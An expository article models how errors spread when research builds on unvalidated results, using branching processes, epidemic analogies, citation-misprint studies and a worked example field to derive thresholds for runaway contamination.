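# Models of how errors compound when research builds on results not yet validated

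## What the models describe

A paper, proof or piece of software usually takes earlier findings, methods or data as given and adds to them. If any of those are wrong, the new work may be wrong too, however careful its author was. Models of compounding error estimate how many later results inherit a mistake before somebody finds it, and what share of a field is unsound as a consequence. A *result* here is a unit of research that others can build on, such as a finding, theorem, method or dataset.

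Most of the mathematics comes from other fields. John von Neumann studied computing with unreliable components in 1952, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). He had noticed that animal brains carry out long chains of computation reliably although their parts are noisy, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts, and he showed that circuits can do the same if each part errs rarely enough. Branching theory grew out of a Victorian worry that aristocratic surnames were dying out. It follows a lineage in which each member leaves a random number of offspring, and epidemiologists count infections in much the same way. Research differs from a circuit because nobody designs the literature or can have every result duplicated. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) developed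 a theory for this case in *Is This Correct?*, which introduced the *cumulative knowledge process*, a mathematical model of a growing body of results with random errors and local checks. They remark that work on scientific error had mostly ignored research that is wrong because its inputs are wrong.

In the 2022 paper's model, each result builds on exactly one earlier result. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) allows a result to build on several. Both models assume that the people who find errors in a result are often those who build on it.

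### A graph of seven results

A *dependency graph* represents each result as a point, with an arrow to every later result that builds on it. In an example with seven results, A is a dataset and B is a measuring method, and neither builds on earlier results. C analyses the data in A, and D applies method B to the same data. E extends C, and F combines C with D. G improves method B, and its introduction mentions C as an interesting application but doesn't build on it. The arrows are therefore A to C, A to D, B to D, B to G, C to E, C to F and D to F. They always point forward in time, so the graph contains no loops.

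If many of the labels in dataset A are wrong, C and D inherit the error directly, E inherits it through C, and F inherits it by two routes. B and G are unaffected. The one mistake spoils five of the seven results, even though the work behind four of those five was done correctly. If the mistake were in D instead, it would spoil only D and F.

A result is *contaminated* if an error, either its own or inherited, makes it wrong or unsupported. The *error rate*, ε, is the probability that a new result contains a mistake of its own, whether or not the results it builds on are contaminated. Because ε excludes inherited errors, a field with an error rate of 5% can have far more than 5% of its results contaminated. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call a result "conditionally true" if its own reasoning holds and "conditionally false" if it contains a mistake of its own. A result counts as true only if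 it and everything it builds on are conditionally true. In the example, E is conditionally true but contaminated.

Their remaining label, "proclaimed false", marks results publicly known to be wrong. All other results look the same to an outside observer. A *live result* is one that is not publicly known to be wrong and that others still build on. If somebody exposes the bad labels in A, then A stops being live, but E stays live until somebody traces the errors from A to E.

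The word "unsupported" in the definition covers claims that lack good evidence, whether or not they are true. *Nature* published a paper on cell death by Narayan and colleagues in December 2012 and retracted it in February 2014, after other groups could not reproduce its findings. Two later papers, by people unconnected with either side, suggested that the findings were right. Anyone who had built on the paper in the meantime was relying on a claim without good evidence.

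### Load-bearing inputs and passing citations

A *load-bearing input* is an earlier result whose falsity would make the new result false or unsupported. Only load-bearing inputs transmit errors, and m is the average number of them per result. G cites C, but the graph has no arrow from C to G because G does not depend on C being true.

Papers also cite many works that they don't build on. *Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) retells the story of a nonexistent article by the computer scientist Gerard Salton that more than 300 papers have cited. Somebody had merged the references for two real papers, so none of the citing papers could have relied on the article's contents. Sociologists of science have sorted citations by function since the 1970s. Chubin and Moitra's 1975 scheme, which *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) uses, separates essential references from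 supplementary ones (some of them merely "perfunctory") and from references that reject the cited work. Readers can find it hard to tell which function a citation serves. Simons revisits a single footnote that a critic showed could be read as a perfunctory mention, as extra information or as a veiled rebuke.

The dependency graph can be much smaller than the citation graph. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) found a network of 1,626 papers connected by chains of citation to the retracted Narayan paper, of which only 57 cited it directly. About half of those 57 were reviews. In the original research papers, the citation was mostly in the introduction or discussion, with three citations in results sections and one in a methods section. They then read the ten papers further down the chains whose subject matched, and found no trace of the retracted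 claim in any of them. This is only one case, barely two years after publication, and a keyword search would miss an unstated dependence. Still, counting all 1,626 papers as contaminated would have greatly overstated how far the error spread.

In cell biology, by contrast, new results do depend on the shared input. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, identified 32,755 articles reporting research on misidentified cell lines, meaning cultures that are not the cells their label claims. They put the citations to these articles at over 500,000, and warn that some of those are negative or purely ritual. Whether an error in an input matters depends on how the new study uses that input. One misidentified line, ALVA-31, entered the literature in 1993 as a new human prostate cancer line, but in 2001 it turned out to be the same as an older one, PC-3. For many purposes the mix-up may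 do little harm, since both are prostate cancer. But one team tested its ALVA-31 finding on PC-3 to rule out an effect peculiar to one type of cell, and so compared a cell line with itself.

Estimates of m are rough. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016) reports that authors judged about 16% of their own references highly influential. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 18.9% of references supplied an essential component, such as a definition or a tool. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) gives about 12% for computer-science papers with at least one influential citation. The average reference list grew from 29 entries in 2003 to 45 in 2019, according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026). Applying these percentages to lists of those lengths gives roughly three to nine influential references per paper. Not all of these are load-bearing, though, since a paper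 can take its central idea from an earlier one and still be correct if the earlier one is wrong. Three load-bearing inputs per result is a reasonable, fairly modest starting figure.

### When nobody checks

With no checking at all, the calculation needs only the multiplication rule of probability. (The figures for chains and trees of results below are own calculations from textbook theory, and so are those for the running example.) A result is clean if it and every result beneath it are free of mistakes of their own. If mistakes occur independently and n distinct results are involved, counting the newest, the probability is

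(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If 20 results each rest on the one before, and each step has a 2% chance of error, the last result is correct with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. It has about a one in three chance of being wrong, even though 98% of individual steps are sound.

Errors compound faster when each result rests on more than one input. If every result rests on two inputs, each of those on two more, and so on down five levels with no input shared, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 results, and the one at the top is clean with probability 0.98⁶³, or 0.28. That is much worse than for the 20-step chain, despite there being only five levels, because the number of ancestors grows geometrically with each level. Sharing inputs reduces the risk because fewer distinct results can be wrong. In the seven-result graph, for example, F depends on dataset A by two routes, but A counts only once in the calculation.

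The same calculation applies to the steps of a single proof. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) calculates that, at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) applies the calculation to language models and finds that 99% accuracy per step over 1,000 steps leaves a 0.004% chance that the whole argument is right. People still trust long proofs, and they have reason to. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* points out that several separate arguments often support the same claim, so the claim can survive an error in one of them. The simple formula doesn't account for this independent support or for people rechecking earlier steps.

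### The detection lag

The *detection lag*, L, is the mean time from a contaminated result's appearance to its public rejection. That time varies widely between cases. The Narayan paper stood for fourteen months, the misidentification of ALVA-31 became public after eight years, and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of the MMR vaccine stood for twelve years before its full retraction. An average over such cases will be too short because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

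Rejection does not always end reuse, either. *Self-correction in science* describes a paper that collected 232 citations in the two years before its retraction in 2007 and 1,192 afterwards, very often with no sign that the citing authors knew of the retraction. Horbach and Halffman found 20 articles that used ALVA-31 after its exposure, the latest from 2016. In the simple models, building stops on the day of rejection. Where it continues, L should be longer than the retraction dates suggest.

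The *growth rate*, g, is the number of new results per live result per year. It is a poor measure of danger by itself. The danger depends on g × L, where L is the detection lag. This product is the amount of new research, per live result, that appears while an error is still hidden. A field that doubles its growth rate and halves its detection lag produces the same graph as before in half the time. If it doubles the growth rate without changing the lag, twice as much research gets built on each error.

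Epidemics work this way too, with symptoms corresponding to the public rejection of a result. *Avian Influenza* attributes the quick containment of SARS in 2003 mainly to people not being contagious before they had symptoms, which let health workers find cases in time. Influenza spreads before symptoms appear, so isolating the sick is much less effective. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* says more generally that whether isolating people with symptoms can control an outbreak depends on how many others each case infects and how much of that happens while symptoms are few.

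### The running example

One imaginary field will serve throughout. The table gives its starting values, along with three further quantities that the models need.

| Quantity | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ε | Chance that a new result contains a mistake of its own | 5% |
| Load-bearing inputs, m | Average number per new result | 3 |
| Growth rate, g | New results per live result per year | 0.1 |
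| Detection lag, L | Mean time from a contaminated result's appearance to its public rejection | 2 years |
| Reproduction number, R | Average number of results that build directly on a contaminated result before it is caught | Follows from m, g and L |
| Unvalidated inputs per result, U | Average number of load-bearing inputs used before an error in them would have been caught | Follows from m, g and L |
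| Utilisation, u | Results arriving for checking, divided by the number that can be checked in the same time | Depends on checking capacity |

If the field has 1,000 live results, it produces 100 new ones a year. About five of those contain a fresh mistake, and the 100 use 300 load-bearing inputs in total. Without any checking, a result with two levels of inputs beneath it (13 results in all, none shared) would have a 0.51 probability of being free of both fresh and inherited mistakes. With three levels (40 results), the probability drops to 0.13. R and U both measure how much research builds on unchecked results. R counts forward from a wrong result, while U counts back from a new one.

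### What "runs away" can mean

People who worry that errors will "run away" may mean any of several outcomes, and a field can suffer one without the others.

In some papers, errors compound when the descendants of a single mistake never die out. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call this survival of error effects. Surviving errors can still become a smaller share of the literature. If the descendants of one mistake increase by 5% a year while the literature grows by 10% a year, they never disappear, but after fifty years their share is about a tenth of what it was at the start.

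From here on, *runaway contamination* means that the contaminated share of results grows, however small it is at first. This happens when U exceeds one. If a small fraction c of unvalidated results is contaminated, a new result has a chance of roughly U × c of inheriting an error from them. When U is above one, that chance is greater than c, so contamination increases with each round of research. If U is below one, inherited contamination shrinks each round, and only new mistakes sustain contamination. Runaway growth can still level off well short of the whole field, because a second bad input doesn't make a contaminated result any more contaminated.

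In the most pessimistic reading, nearly all live results are contaminated. A field can reach that state through a very high error rate alone, without any inherited error, or over successive generations of research, as in a model from *The Certainty Bound* (2026). In that model, a follow-up to a false finding is always false, and a follow-up to a true finding has a probability π of being true before anyone tests it. Testing and publication then favour true hypotheses over false ones by a factor Λ. If πΛ is one or less, the share of true findings falls towards zero over the generations. If it is above one, the share settles at (πΛ − 1) / (π(Λ − 1)). If π is one half and the test catches 80% of true effects and lets through 5% of false ones, Λ is 16 and the share settles at 93%. If worse testing lowers Λ below two with π unchanged, the share falls towards zero.

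## How far one undetected error spreads

Suppose a new result is wrong although everything it builds on is sound. Other researchers build on it at the usual rate until somebody exposes it, and each result that rests on it gathers dependents of its own in the same way. A *branching process*, the kind of model first used for surnames, describes this growth. It needs only the number of direct dependents that a contaminated result tends to get, and the assumption that every dependent then repeats the process independently of the others. The original mistake and everything descended from it form a *line*. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations from textbook branching theory.)

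### The reproduction number

The average number of direct dependents is the reproduction number, R. A field with N live results produces g × N new ones a year, and these use m × g × N load-bearing inputs. If researchers choose among the live results at random, each live result supplies m × g of those inputs a year on average. In the running example that is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or one new dependent every three years and four months. A contaminated result stays in use for L years on average, so

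R = m × g × L.

With a lag of two years, R is 0.6.

The original mistake has R direct dependents on average, those have R² dependents between them, and so on. Counting the original too, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below one.

For the running example, this gives 2.5 contaminated results per mistake. The total climbs steeply as R approaches one. Lengthening the lag from two years to three would raise R to 0.9 and quadruple the total to 10. At a lag of three years and four months, R reaches one and the total is no longer finite.

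Individual mistakes vary widely around these averages. If every lag in the running example is exactly two years, 55% of mistakes never have another result built on them. About one in 28 spoils ten or more results, and these mistakes account for a fifth of all the contamination.

The expected total depends on the lags only through their average. *On expected durations of birth-death processes* (Ball, Britton and Neal, 2014) extends this classical result to related quantities, including the average time until the last member of a line is gone. When R is below one, that time is −ln(1 − R)/R times the average lag, which is about three years in the running example and nearly eight if the lag is three years.

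### Whether the line dies out

Let q be the probability that a line eventually dies out. If the original has n direct dependents, all n of their lines must die out too, which happens with probability qⁿ because the lines are independent. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …,

where p(n) is the probability of exactly n direct dependents. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, derive this equation for the traditional case of fathers and sons. The value q = 1 always solves it. When R is at most one there is no smaller solution, so every line ends. (The exception is a field where each result has exactly one dependent, with no randomness at all.) When R is above one a smaller solution appears, and that is the true probability of dying out. At exactly one, every line ends and yet the expected total is infinite, because a few lines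 become enormous first.

Solving for q requires the probabilities p(n), and these depend on how the lags vary. The simplest assumption is that an error has the same chance of discovery every month, however long it has already stood. Lags then follow an *exponential distribution*, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The next thing to happen to a contaminated result is either its discovery, with probability 1/(1 + R), or a new dependent, with probability R/(1 + R). In the latter case there are two live contaminated results, and both of their lines must die out:

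q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q².

The solutions are 1 and 1/R. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) notes that applied work on epidemics often uses 1/R as an approximation. At R = 1.5, the running example's value with a five-year lag, a line dies out with probability 2/3 and survives forever with probability 1/3.

If every lag is instead exactly five years, the number of direct dependents follows a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a steady rate over a fixed period. The equation becomes q = e^(−R(1 − q)). Solving it numerically for R = 1.5 gives q = 0.42, so a line survives with probability 0.58.

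The average lag is the same in both cases, so this difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution. Exponential lags include many quick discoveries, so 40% of mistakes never get a dependent, compared with 22% when all lags are equal. A line is easiest to end at the start, when it consists of one or two results. Similarly, in the epidemic paper, an outbreak is more likely to establish itself when the number of new cases varies less from one infected person to the next.

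This offers little reassurance when a field's R is well above one. The running example produces five new mistakes a year, so the chance that at least one starts a surviving line within two years is 98%, even with exponential lags. A surviving line need not mean runaway contamination, since the rest of the literature grows too.

### When exposing the original withdraws its descendants

So far we have assumed that exposing a wrong result has no effect on the results built on it, so each of those must be caught separately. We now assume instead that the field withdraws everything descended from the original mistake on the day somebody exposes it, and that nobody catches any of the descendants before then. No line of errors can outlast that discovery, so the only thing left to calculate is how large the line has become by then.

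Before the error is discovered, each contaminated result gains m × g dependents a year and none drops out, so the average size of the line after t years is e^(mgt). Probabilists call this a Yule process, after Udny Yule, who used it in the 1920s to explain why some genera contain many more species than others. If discovery always takes L years, the average size at discovery is e^R, which is 1.8 at R = 0.6 and 4.5 at R = 1.5.

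The outcome is much worse with exponential lags. The average number of results a mistake contaminates, itself included, is 1/(1 − R) for R below one, which is the same 2.5 as before in the running example, but it is infinite once R reaches one. This number follows the *Yule–Simon distribution*. At R = 1, the probability that a mistake contaminates at least k results is 1/k, so half of all mistakes contaminate no other results, while one in a thousand contaminates a thousand or more. The average is then the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

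*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the general mechanism, which it credits to Reed and Hughes. If things grow exponentially and stop at exponentially distributed times, their final sizes follow a power law, in which the frequency of a size falls as a fixed power of that size. The paper also explains that when a power law has an infinite average, any actual collection of cases still has a finite one, but it depends so heavily on the largest case that it is a poor guide to the next collection. American surnames show how lopsided such a distribution can be, with about 75% of people having names from the most common 1%.

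Most of the damage comes from errors discovered late, because the number of affected results grows exponentially with time while the chance that the error is still undetected falls exponentially. The table shows this for the running example with an average lag of five years, which gives R = 1.5.

| Years until discovery | Chance that a mistake stands at least this long | Average number contaminated if discovered then |
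|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 14% | 20 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 403 |
| 30 | 0.25% | 8,103 |

A delay in discovering a mistake is 18% less likely with each extra year, but the number contaminated rises by 35%. Long delays therefore contribute more to the average than short ones, even though they are rarer. When R is below one, the likelihood falls faster than the contamination rises, so the average is finite, but late discoveries still account for a disproportionate share of it. At R = 0.6, fewer than one mistake in a hundred stands for over ten years, and those mistakes cause 14% of the contamination.

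A real field contains a finite number of results, so its average can't be infinite. When the model gives an infinite average, the size of the field or the longest possible delay determines the real one. The infinite result also depends on the exponential assumption holding for delays of decades, and only measurement can show whether it does.

### Tracing from any member of the line

Someone who finds that a late result fails might trace the fault back to its source, and then forward to everything else that rests on it. It is therefore pessimistic to assume that an error and the results built on it can be exposed only by checking the original. Bertoin (2022) studies an epidemic version of this tracing in *A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation*. Some infections are traceable, such as those between relatives, and others are not. Random testing finds infected people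 one at a time, and each positive test leads to the isolation of everyone linked to that person by traceable infections.

Bertoin proves that the epidemic is certain to end if and only if the rate of detection is at least as high as the rate of untraceable infection, however frequent traceable infections are. For research, this means that if people can trace a fraction p of load-bearing links, every line ends when (1 − p) × R is at most one. At R = 1.5 with exponential lags, tracing a third of the links is enough. The average size of a cluster at its discovery is 1 + pR, and cluster sizes do not follow a power law, because a larger cluster gives people more places to notice that something is wrong.

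The next table compares the average number of results that each mistake contaminates, counting the original, under the different assumptions. The last row is for the case where every link is traceable.

| Effect of a discovery | R = 0.6, equal lags | R = 0.6, exponential lags | R = 1.5, equal lags | R = 1.5, exponential lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exposed result goes | 2.5 | 2.5 | No finite average | No finite average |
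| Exposing the original withdraws the line | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | No finite average |
| Exposing any member withdraws the line | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

If errors take equally long to detect in every result, it makes no difference whether people can discover the original error through any result in the line or only through the original, because the original is the oldest and people always find its error first.

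Practice falls well short of the last two rows. Some biologists kept using ALVA-31 after its exposure, and a retraction notice usually concerns a single paper. *Exact and approximate formulas for contact tracing on random trees* (2019) distinguishes one-step tracing, which stops at an infected person's immediate contacts, from recursive tracing, which continues from each newly found case. Warning the authors who built directly on a retracted paper would be one-step tracing, and would miss work that relied on the paper indirectly.

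Links can also be lost. *A growth-fragmentation-isolation process on random recursive trees and contact tracing* (2021) models an epidemic in which contacts can become impossible to trace because the record of who infected whom disappears. Something similar happens when a result becomes so standard that nobody cites it any more. Simkin and Roychowdhury note, for example, that hardly any of the papers that use Euler's gamma function refer to Euler.

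Measuring only the lines detected so far can underestimate their typical size. Bertoin finds that in a growing epidemic, the clusters isolated so far are smaller on average than a typical cluster is at detection, and waiting longer does not remove the bias. New clusters appear so fast that recent ones always make up a large share of the total, and the only recent ones already counted are those that testing found quickly. The bias disappears if growth is slower than exponential.

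### Misprints as tracers

Papers seldom record which earlier results they actually depend on, so tracing an error through the literature takes a lot of work. Misprinted references are easier to trace. If the same wrong page number appears in dozens of papers, most of the authors must have copied it from one another.

Simkin and Roychowdhury counted the misprints in citations to twelve well-known physics papers. One paper, published by Kosterlitz and Thouless in 1973, had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Misprints appeared in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. On the simplest reading, 45 authors made a mistake and the other 151 copied one, so at most 23% of these 196 authors took the reference from the original paper. After refining the calculation and applying it to all twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors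 copy about 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

Simkin and Roychowdhury test some of the objections to this. An author may repeat their own slip, but counting every repeat by overlapping groups of authors as a single event only raises the 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduces errors. Of 88 misprints they checked against the articles themselves, 16 were not there. Two people might also make the same slip by chance, but a typical reference has over fifty likely slips, so even a slip with a one in fifty chance should have appeared only about four times among the 196 misprints, far fewer than 78.

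There is good evidence that people copy citations, but weaker evidence that they don't read the papers they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated that only about 20% of citers read the original, but a person can read a paper carefully and still copy its page number from another paper's reference list. They later acknowledged that copying does not strictly prove that someone hasn't read the paper.

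Each distinct misprint appears an average of 4.4 times among the 196, comparable to the 2.5 contaminated results per mistake in the running example. The counts are also very uneven, with most misprints appearing once and a few appearing dozens of times. To explain this, Simkin and Roychowdhury suppose that each new citer finds the reference in a random paper that already cites the original, usually copies it, and occasionally introduces a new misprint. The number of times a misprint appears then follows a Yule–Simon distribution, as does the size of a line when the time to discover its error is exponentially distributed.

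Simkin and Roychowdhury also treat citation as a branching process. In their model, authors take about a tenth of their references from the previous year's papers and copy the rest from those papers' reference lists. Each citation therefore leads to 0.9 further citations the following year on average, so citations to any paper eventually stop. If the total number of citations grows by 5% a year, the average rises to 0.945. If papers also differ in how likely authors are to select them, the average exceeds one for the most attractive 5% or so, and about one paper in 400 goes on attracting citations forever. Those papers' share of all citations still shrinks, because the literature grows faster than their citations do. Simkin and Roychowdhury are unsure whether such papers exist outside the model, and the one-in-400 figure depends on how they assumed attractiveness varies.

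Misprints in citations show that details pass from paper to paper without anybody checking the source, and many inherited errors depend on this lack of checking. Misprints don't show how often a wrong finding makes later findings wrong, because a wrong page number doesn't make the citing paper's findings false, and many of those findings probably don't depend on the copied reference. Misprints also don't show how long a false finding goes undetected. Few people have any reason to look for a wrong page number, whereas an experiment that rests on a false claim may fail and reveal the error.

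A study by Hoerman and Nowicke, summarised by Simkin and Roychowdhury, comes closer to errors of substance. The sociologists Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when quoting a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six repeated all three distortions. Even the meaning of the passage changed in the process. Seven papers are too few to estimate a rate, and repeating a misquotation does not necessarily make a paper's own conclusions wrong.

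### When descendants overlap

A branching process treats the descendants of a mistake as a tree, in which every contaminated result has exactly one contaminated parent. In research, a contaminated result often has more than one. If dataset A in the seven-result graph is wrong, the branching process counts A, C, D and E once each but counts F twice, because F builds on both C and D. It therefore gives a total of six contaminated results when there are only five.

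Bertoin states the corresponding assumptions for an epidemic, that each new case catches the disease from one person and that the supply of healthy people is unlimited. These assumptions cause little error while contamination is rare. If 1% of available inputs are contaminated, a result with three inputs, one of them contaminated, has only a 2% chance that either of the other two is contaminated as well. If 20% are contaminated, the chance is 36%.

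Overlap within one line begins while the line is still small compared with the field. In a field of 1,000 live results, the first double-counted descendant is likely to appear when the line has about 30 live members, roughly the square root of the field's size. The same reasoning applies in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Ball and colleagues use the birthday problem to analyse epidemics in a closed population, where infection slows because some contacts are with people who already have the disease.

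The total of 1/(1 − R) is therefore an upper limit on the number of distinct results that a mistake contaminates. It is close to the actual number only when lines are short and the field is mostly clean. The survival probabilities also become unreliable, because lines that share a result are not independent. For example, if exposing a result withdraws its descendants, F is withdrawn as soon as somebody exposes either C or D. Lines from separate mistakes also merge, so adding up their expected totals counts some results more than once. In a heavily contaminated field, tracking the contaminated share of all results is easier than counting the descendants of each mistake.

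## What share of new results is contaminated

Two shares describe how much of a field is contaminated. One is the contaminated share of new results, h, and the other is the contaminated share of live results, c. In a field that has settled down, c is the smaller, often by a wide margin, because people keep removing contaminated results from use, whereas new results have not yet been through any such sorting. (Formulas and figures below that carry no source are own calculations from standard models of growing populations.)

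If nobody ever removed errors, the contaminated share h would climb towards one. In a standard random graph model, each new result builds on a fixed number of earlier ones, chosen at random from all existing results, each equally likely. *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph* (2023) derives how many earlier results a new one rests on, directly or through others, and Burghart (2026) restates the formula in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs*. If each result builds on three earlier ones, the thousandth rests on about 160 others on average. At an error rate of 5%, the probability that 160 results are all free of mistakes is about 0.03%. In a field where people check results, they would already have caught many of the errors in the older ones.

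### Counting back from a new result

Let F be the probability that a new result uses an input before anyone would have caught an error in it. The average number of unvalidated inputs per result is then

U = m × F.

Each unvalidated input was itself a new result not long ago, and so it is contaminated with probability h. While h is small, a new result has a chance of about U × h of inheriting an error, on top of the chance ε of containing a mistake of its own. Therefore h = ε + U × h, which gives

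h = ε/(1 − U), if U is below one.

In the running example, F is one sixth, so U is 0.5 and h is 10%. The share of new results that are contaminated is twice the error rate, and about half of the contaminated results contain no mistake of their own.

The error rate scales h, but the formula breaks down at U = 1 whatever the error rate. If U is 1.5 and 1% of recent results are contaminated, then about 1.5% of the next round will be, then 2.25%, and so on, even if researchers stop making new mistakes. Careful work keeps h low when U is below one but only delays the growth when U is above one.

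This conclusion assumes that one bad input is enough to spoil a result. Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2023), in *Broadcasting in random recursive dags*, study a graph in which each new member instead adopts the majority view of its inputs, after misreading each with some probability. The misreading rate does have a threshold in this model, and the majority view in the whole graph is a better guide than a coin toss to what most founding members held only when the rate is below that threshold.

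The error rate can also rise over time. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI systems, describes a "contamination trap" in which valid new discoveries become rarer as a field advances. A checker that wrongly accepts a constant fraction of invalid candidates will then accept more and more bad results for each good one, unless the supply of invalid candidates shrinks just as fast. In the formula above, that would raise ε, and therefore h, without changing U.

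### Inputs drawn evenly from live results

F depends on how old the inputs are compared with the detection lag. Suppose researchers are equally likely to choose any live result as an input, and people catch each contaminated result at a constant rate of 1/L a year, so lags are exponentially distributed. If each member of a population produces g new ones a year, the ages of the living members settle into an exponential distribution with mean 1/g. Britton and Trapman (2013) note in *Stochastic epidemics in growing populations* that the death rate does not affect this distribution. In the running example, the average input is therefore ten years old.

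F is then the probability that one exponential waiting time, the age of the input, is shorter than another, the time needed to catch an error in it. This probability is

F = g/(g + 1/L) = gL/(1 + gL).

With g × L = 0.2, F is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If every lag were exactly two years, F would be the share of inputs less than two years old, which is 1 − e^(−gL), or 18%.

The formula for h assumes that contamination is rare, so that a new result seldom has more than one bad input. The full calculation starts from the fact that a new result is clean only if it contains no mistake of its own and all m of its inputs are clean:

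h = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − c)^m.

In a year, a field with N live results produces gN new ones, of which gNh are contaminated. People also remove cN/L contaminated results, which lowers both the number of contaminated results and the total. Putting these flows together, the share c changes at a rate of g(h − c) − c(1 − c)/L a year. It stops changing when gL(h − c) = c(1 − c). Substituting for h and dividing both sides by 1 − c leaves

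gL[1 − (1 − ε)(1 − c)^(m−1)] = c.

The division discards the solution c = 1, in which every live result is contaminated. Every new result will then be contaminated too, so the field stays in that state.

The table gives the solutions for an error rate of 5% and three inputs per result.

| g × L | Lag if g is 0.1 | U | Contaminated share of live results, c | Contaminated share of new results, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
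| 0.2 | 2 years | 0.50 | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 years | 0.86 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 1.00 | 18% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 8 years | 1.33 | 75% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |

At a lag of two years, the simple formula gives a contaminated share of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. At four years it gives 35%, which is too high, and at five years it gives no finite value, although the exact share is 48%. Increasing the lag from two years to five, a factor of 2.5, raises the exact share about fivefold.

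At a lag of five years, fewer than one in five live results is contaminated, but nearly half of new ones are. Each new result has three chances to pick up a bad input, and nobody has yet had time to check it. Somebody who tested a random sample of the live literature would therefore underestimate how much current work is contaminated.

Reducing the error rate ε helps much less in a badly contaminated field. At a lag of two years, cutting ε from 5% to 0.5% reduces h from 9.5% to 1.0%. At five years, the same cut reduces h from 48% to 19%. At eight years it makes almost no difference, and c stays at about 75%, because inherited errors alone sustain that level.

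In the field with the eight-year lag, the live literature also grows by only 0.6% a year, because researchers add 10% and rejections remove 9.4%.

All these figures are long-run levels, which a field can take decades to reach. If a field starts clean and has a lag of eight years, half of its live results are contaminated after a little over fifty years. A survey in the first decade or two would find much less contamination than the table shows, and its readers could easily mistake a field with U above one for a healthy one.

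### The three thresholds

The field's behaviour changes at three points as g × L, the growth rate times the lag, increases. With three inputs per result and a growth rate of 0.1, these points occur at lags of three years and four months, five years, and ten years.

Lines survive when m × gL exceeds one, which is also when the reproduction number R passes one. For example, at a lag of four years, a surviving line grows by about 5% a year, but the live literature grows by 8%, so the line's share still shrinks.

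**The contaminated share grows from any starting level when (m − 1) × gL exceeds one.** This is equivalent to U > 1, since U = m × gL/(1 + gL). Lines of errors then grow faster than the literature until overlap between them slows their growth, and the contaminated share levels off below 100%.

**Contamination takes over when gL reaches one, if m is two or more.** If nearly every live result is already contaminated, a new one has almost no chance of drawing only clean inputs, so the number of clean results hardly changes. Each contaminated result accounts for g new contaminated ones a year and has a 1/L chance of being removed each year. If gL is below one, contaminated results are removed faster than they are added, and the clean share recovers. If gL is above one, they multiply indefinitely and the clean share shrinks towards zero.

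The first two conditions have close counterparts in epidemiology. Britton and Trapman prove that when a disease enters a growing population, it either dies out, spreads more slowly than the population grows, so that the infected fraction shrinks toward zero, or spreads faster than the population grows until the infected fraction settles at a lasting level. *SEIRS epidemics in growing populations* (Britton and Ouédraogo, 2017) extends this to diseases that kill, and derives one threshold for the number of infected people and another for the fraction. The two threshold quantities equal R and U if each person has g children a year, each infected person infects m × g others a year, infected people die at a rate of 1/L, and there are no other deaths, no recovery and no incubation period.

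The match with the two epidemic models holds only while contamination is rare. In both models, all newborns are healthy and people are infected later, whereas a result can be contaminated only when it is produced. Britton and Ouédraogo also have a third threshold, but it concerns whether deaths from the disease stop the population from growing, so it does not correspond to takeover.

### One input or several

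If every result builds on exactly one earlier result, the equation for the contaminated share reduces to c = ε × gL. U then equals F and can never exceed one, so the share cannot undergo runaway growth. Takeover happens only when ε × gL reaches one. With an error rate of 5% and a growth rate of 0.1, this requires a lag of 200 years, compared with ten years when each result builds on two or more earlier results.

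A second input raises contamination so much because a new result can then be clean only if both inputs are. When 90% of live results are contaminated, one random input is clean 10% of the time, but two are both clean only 1% of the time. With a single input, each clean result produces clean descendants at the same rate regardless of how many other results are contaminated. At a lag of eight years, 4% of live results are contaminated if each result has one input, 17% if each has two, and 75% if each has three.

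The number of inputs matters even more without checking. Burghart proves that when each result takes two or more inputs, nearly all later results descend from any sufficiently early one. By his formula, in a field of a million results with two inputs each, about 99% typically descend from the hundredth result. With one input each, an average of 1% would.

Geneticists have found the same pattern in harmful genetic elements that promote their own transmission. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, these elements need sexual reproduction to spread, because it carries them into new lineages. In an asexual species, such an element stays in one lineage, which tends to lose out to lineages without it. The microbes that insects inherit and carry inside them usually come only from the mother. According to *Inheritance through the cytoplasm*, microbes that fathers also transmit can become very common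 without benefiting their host.

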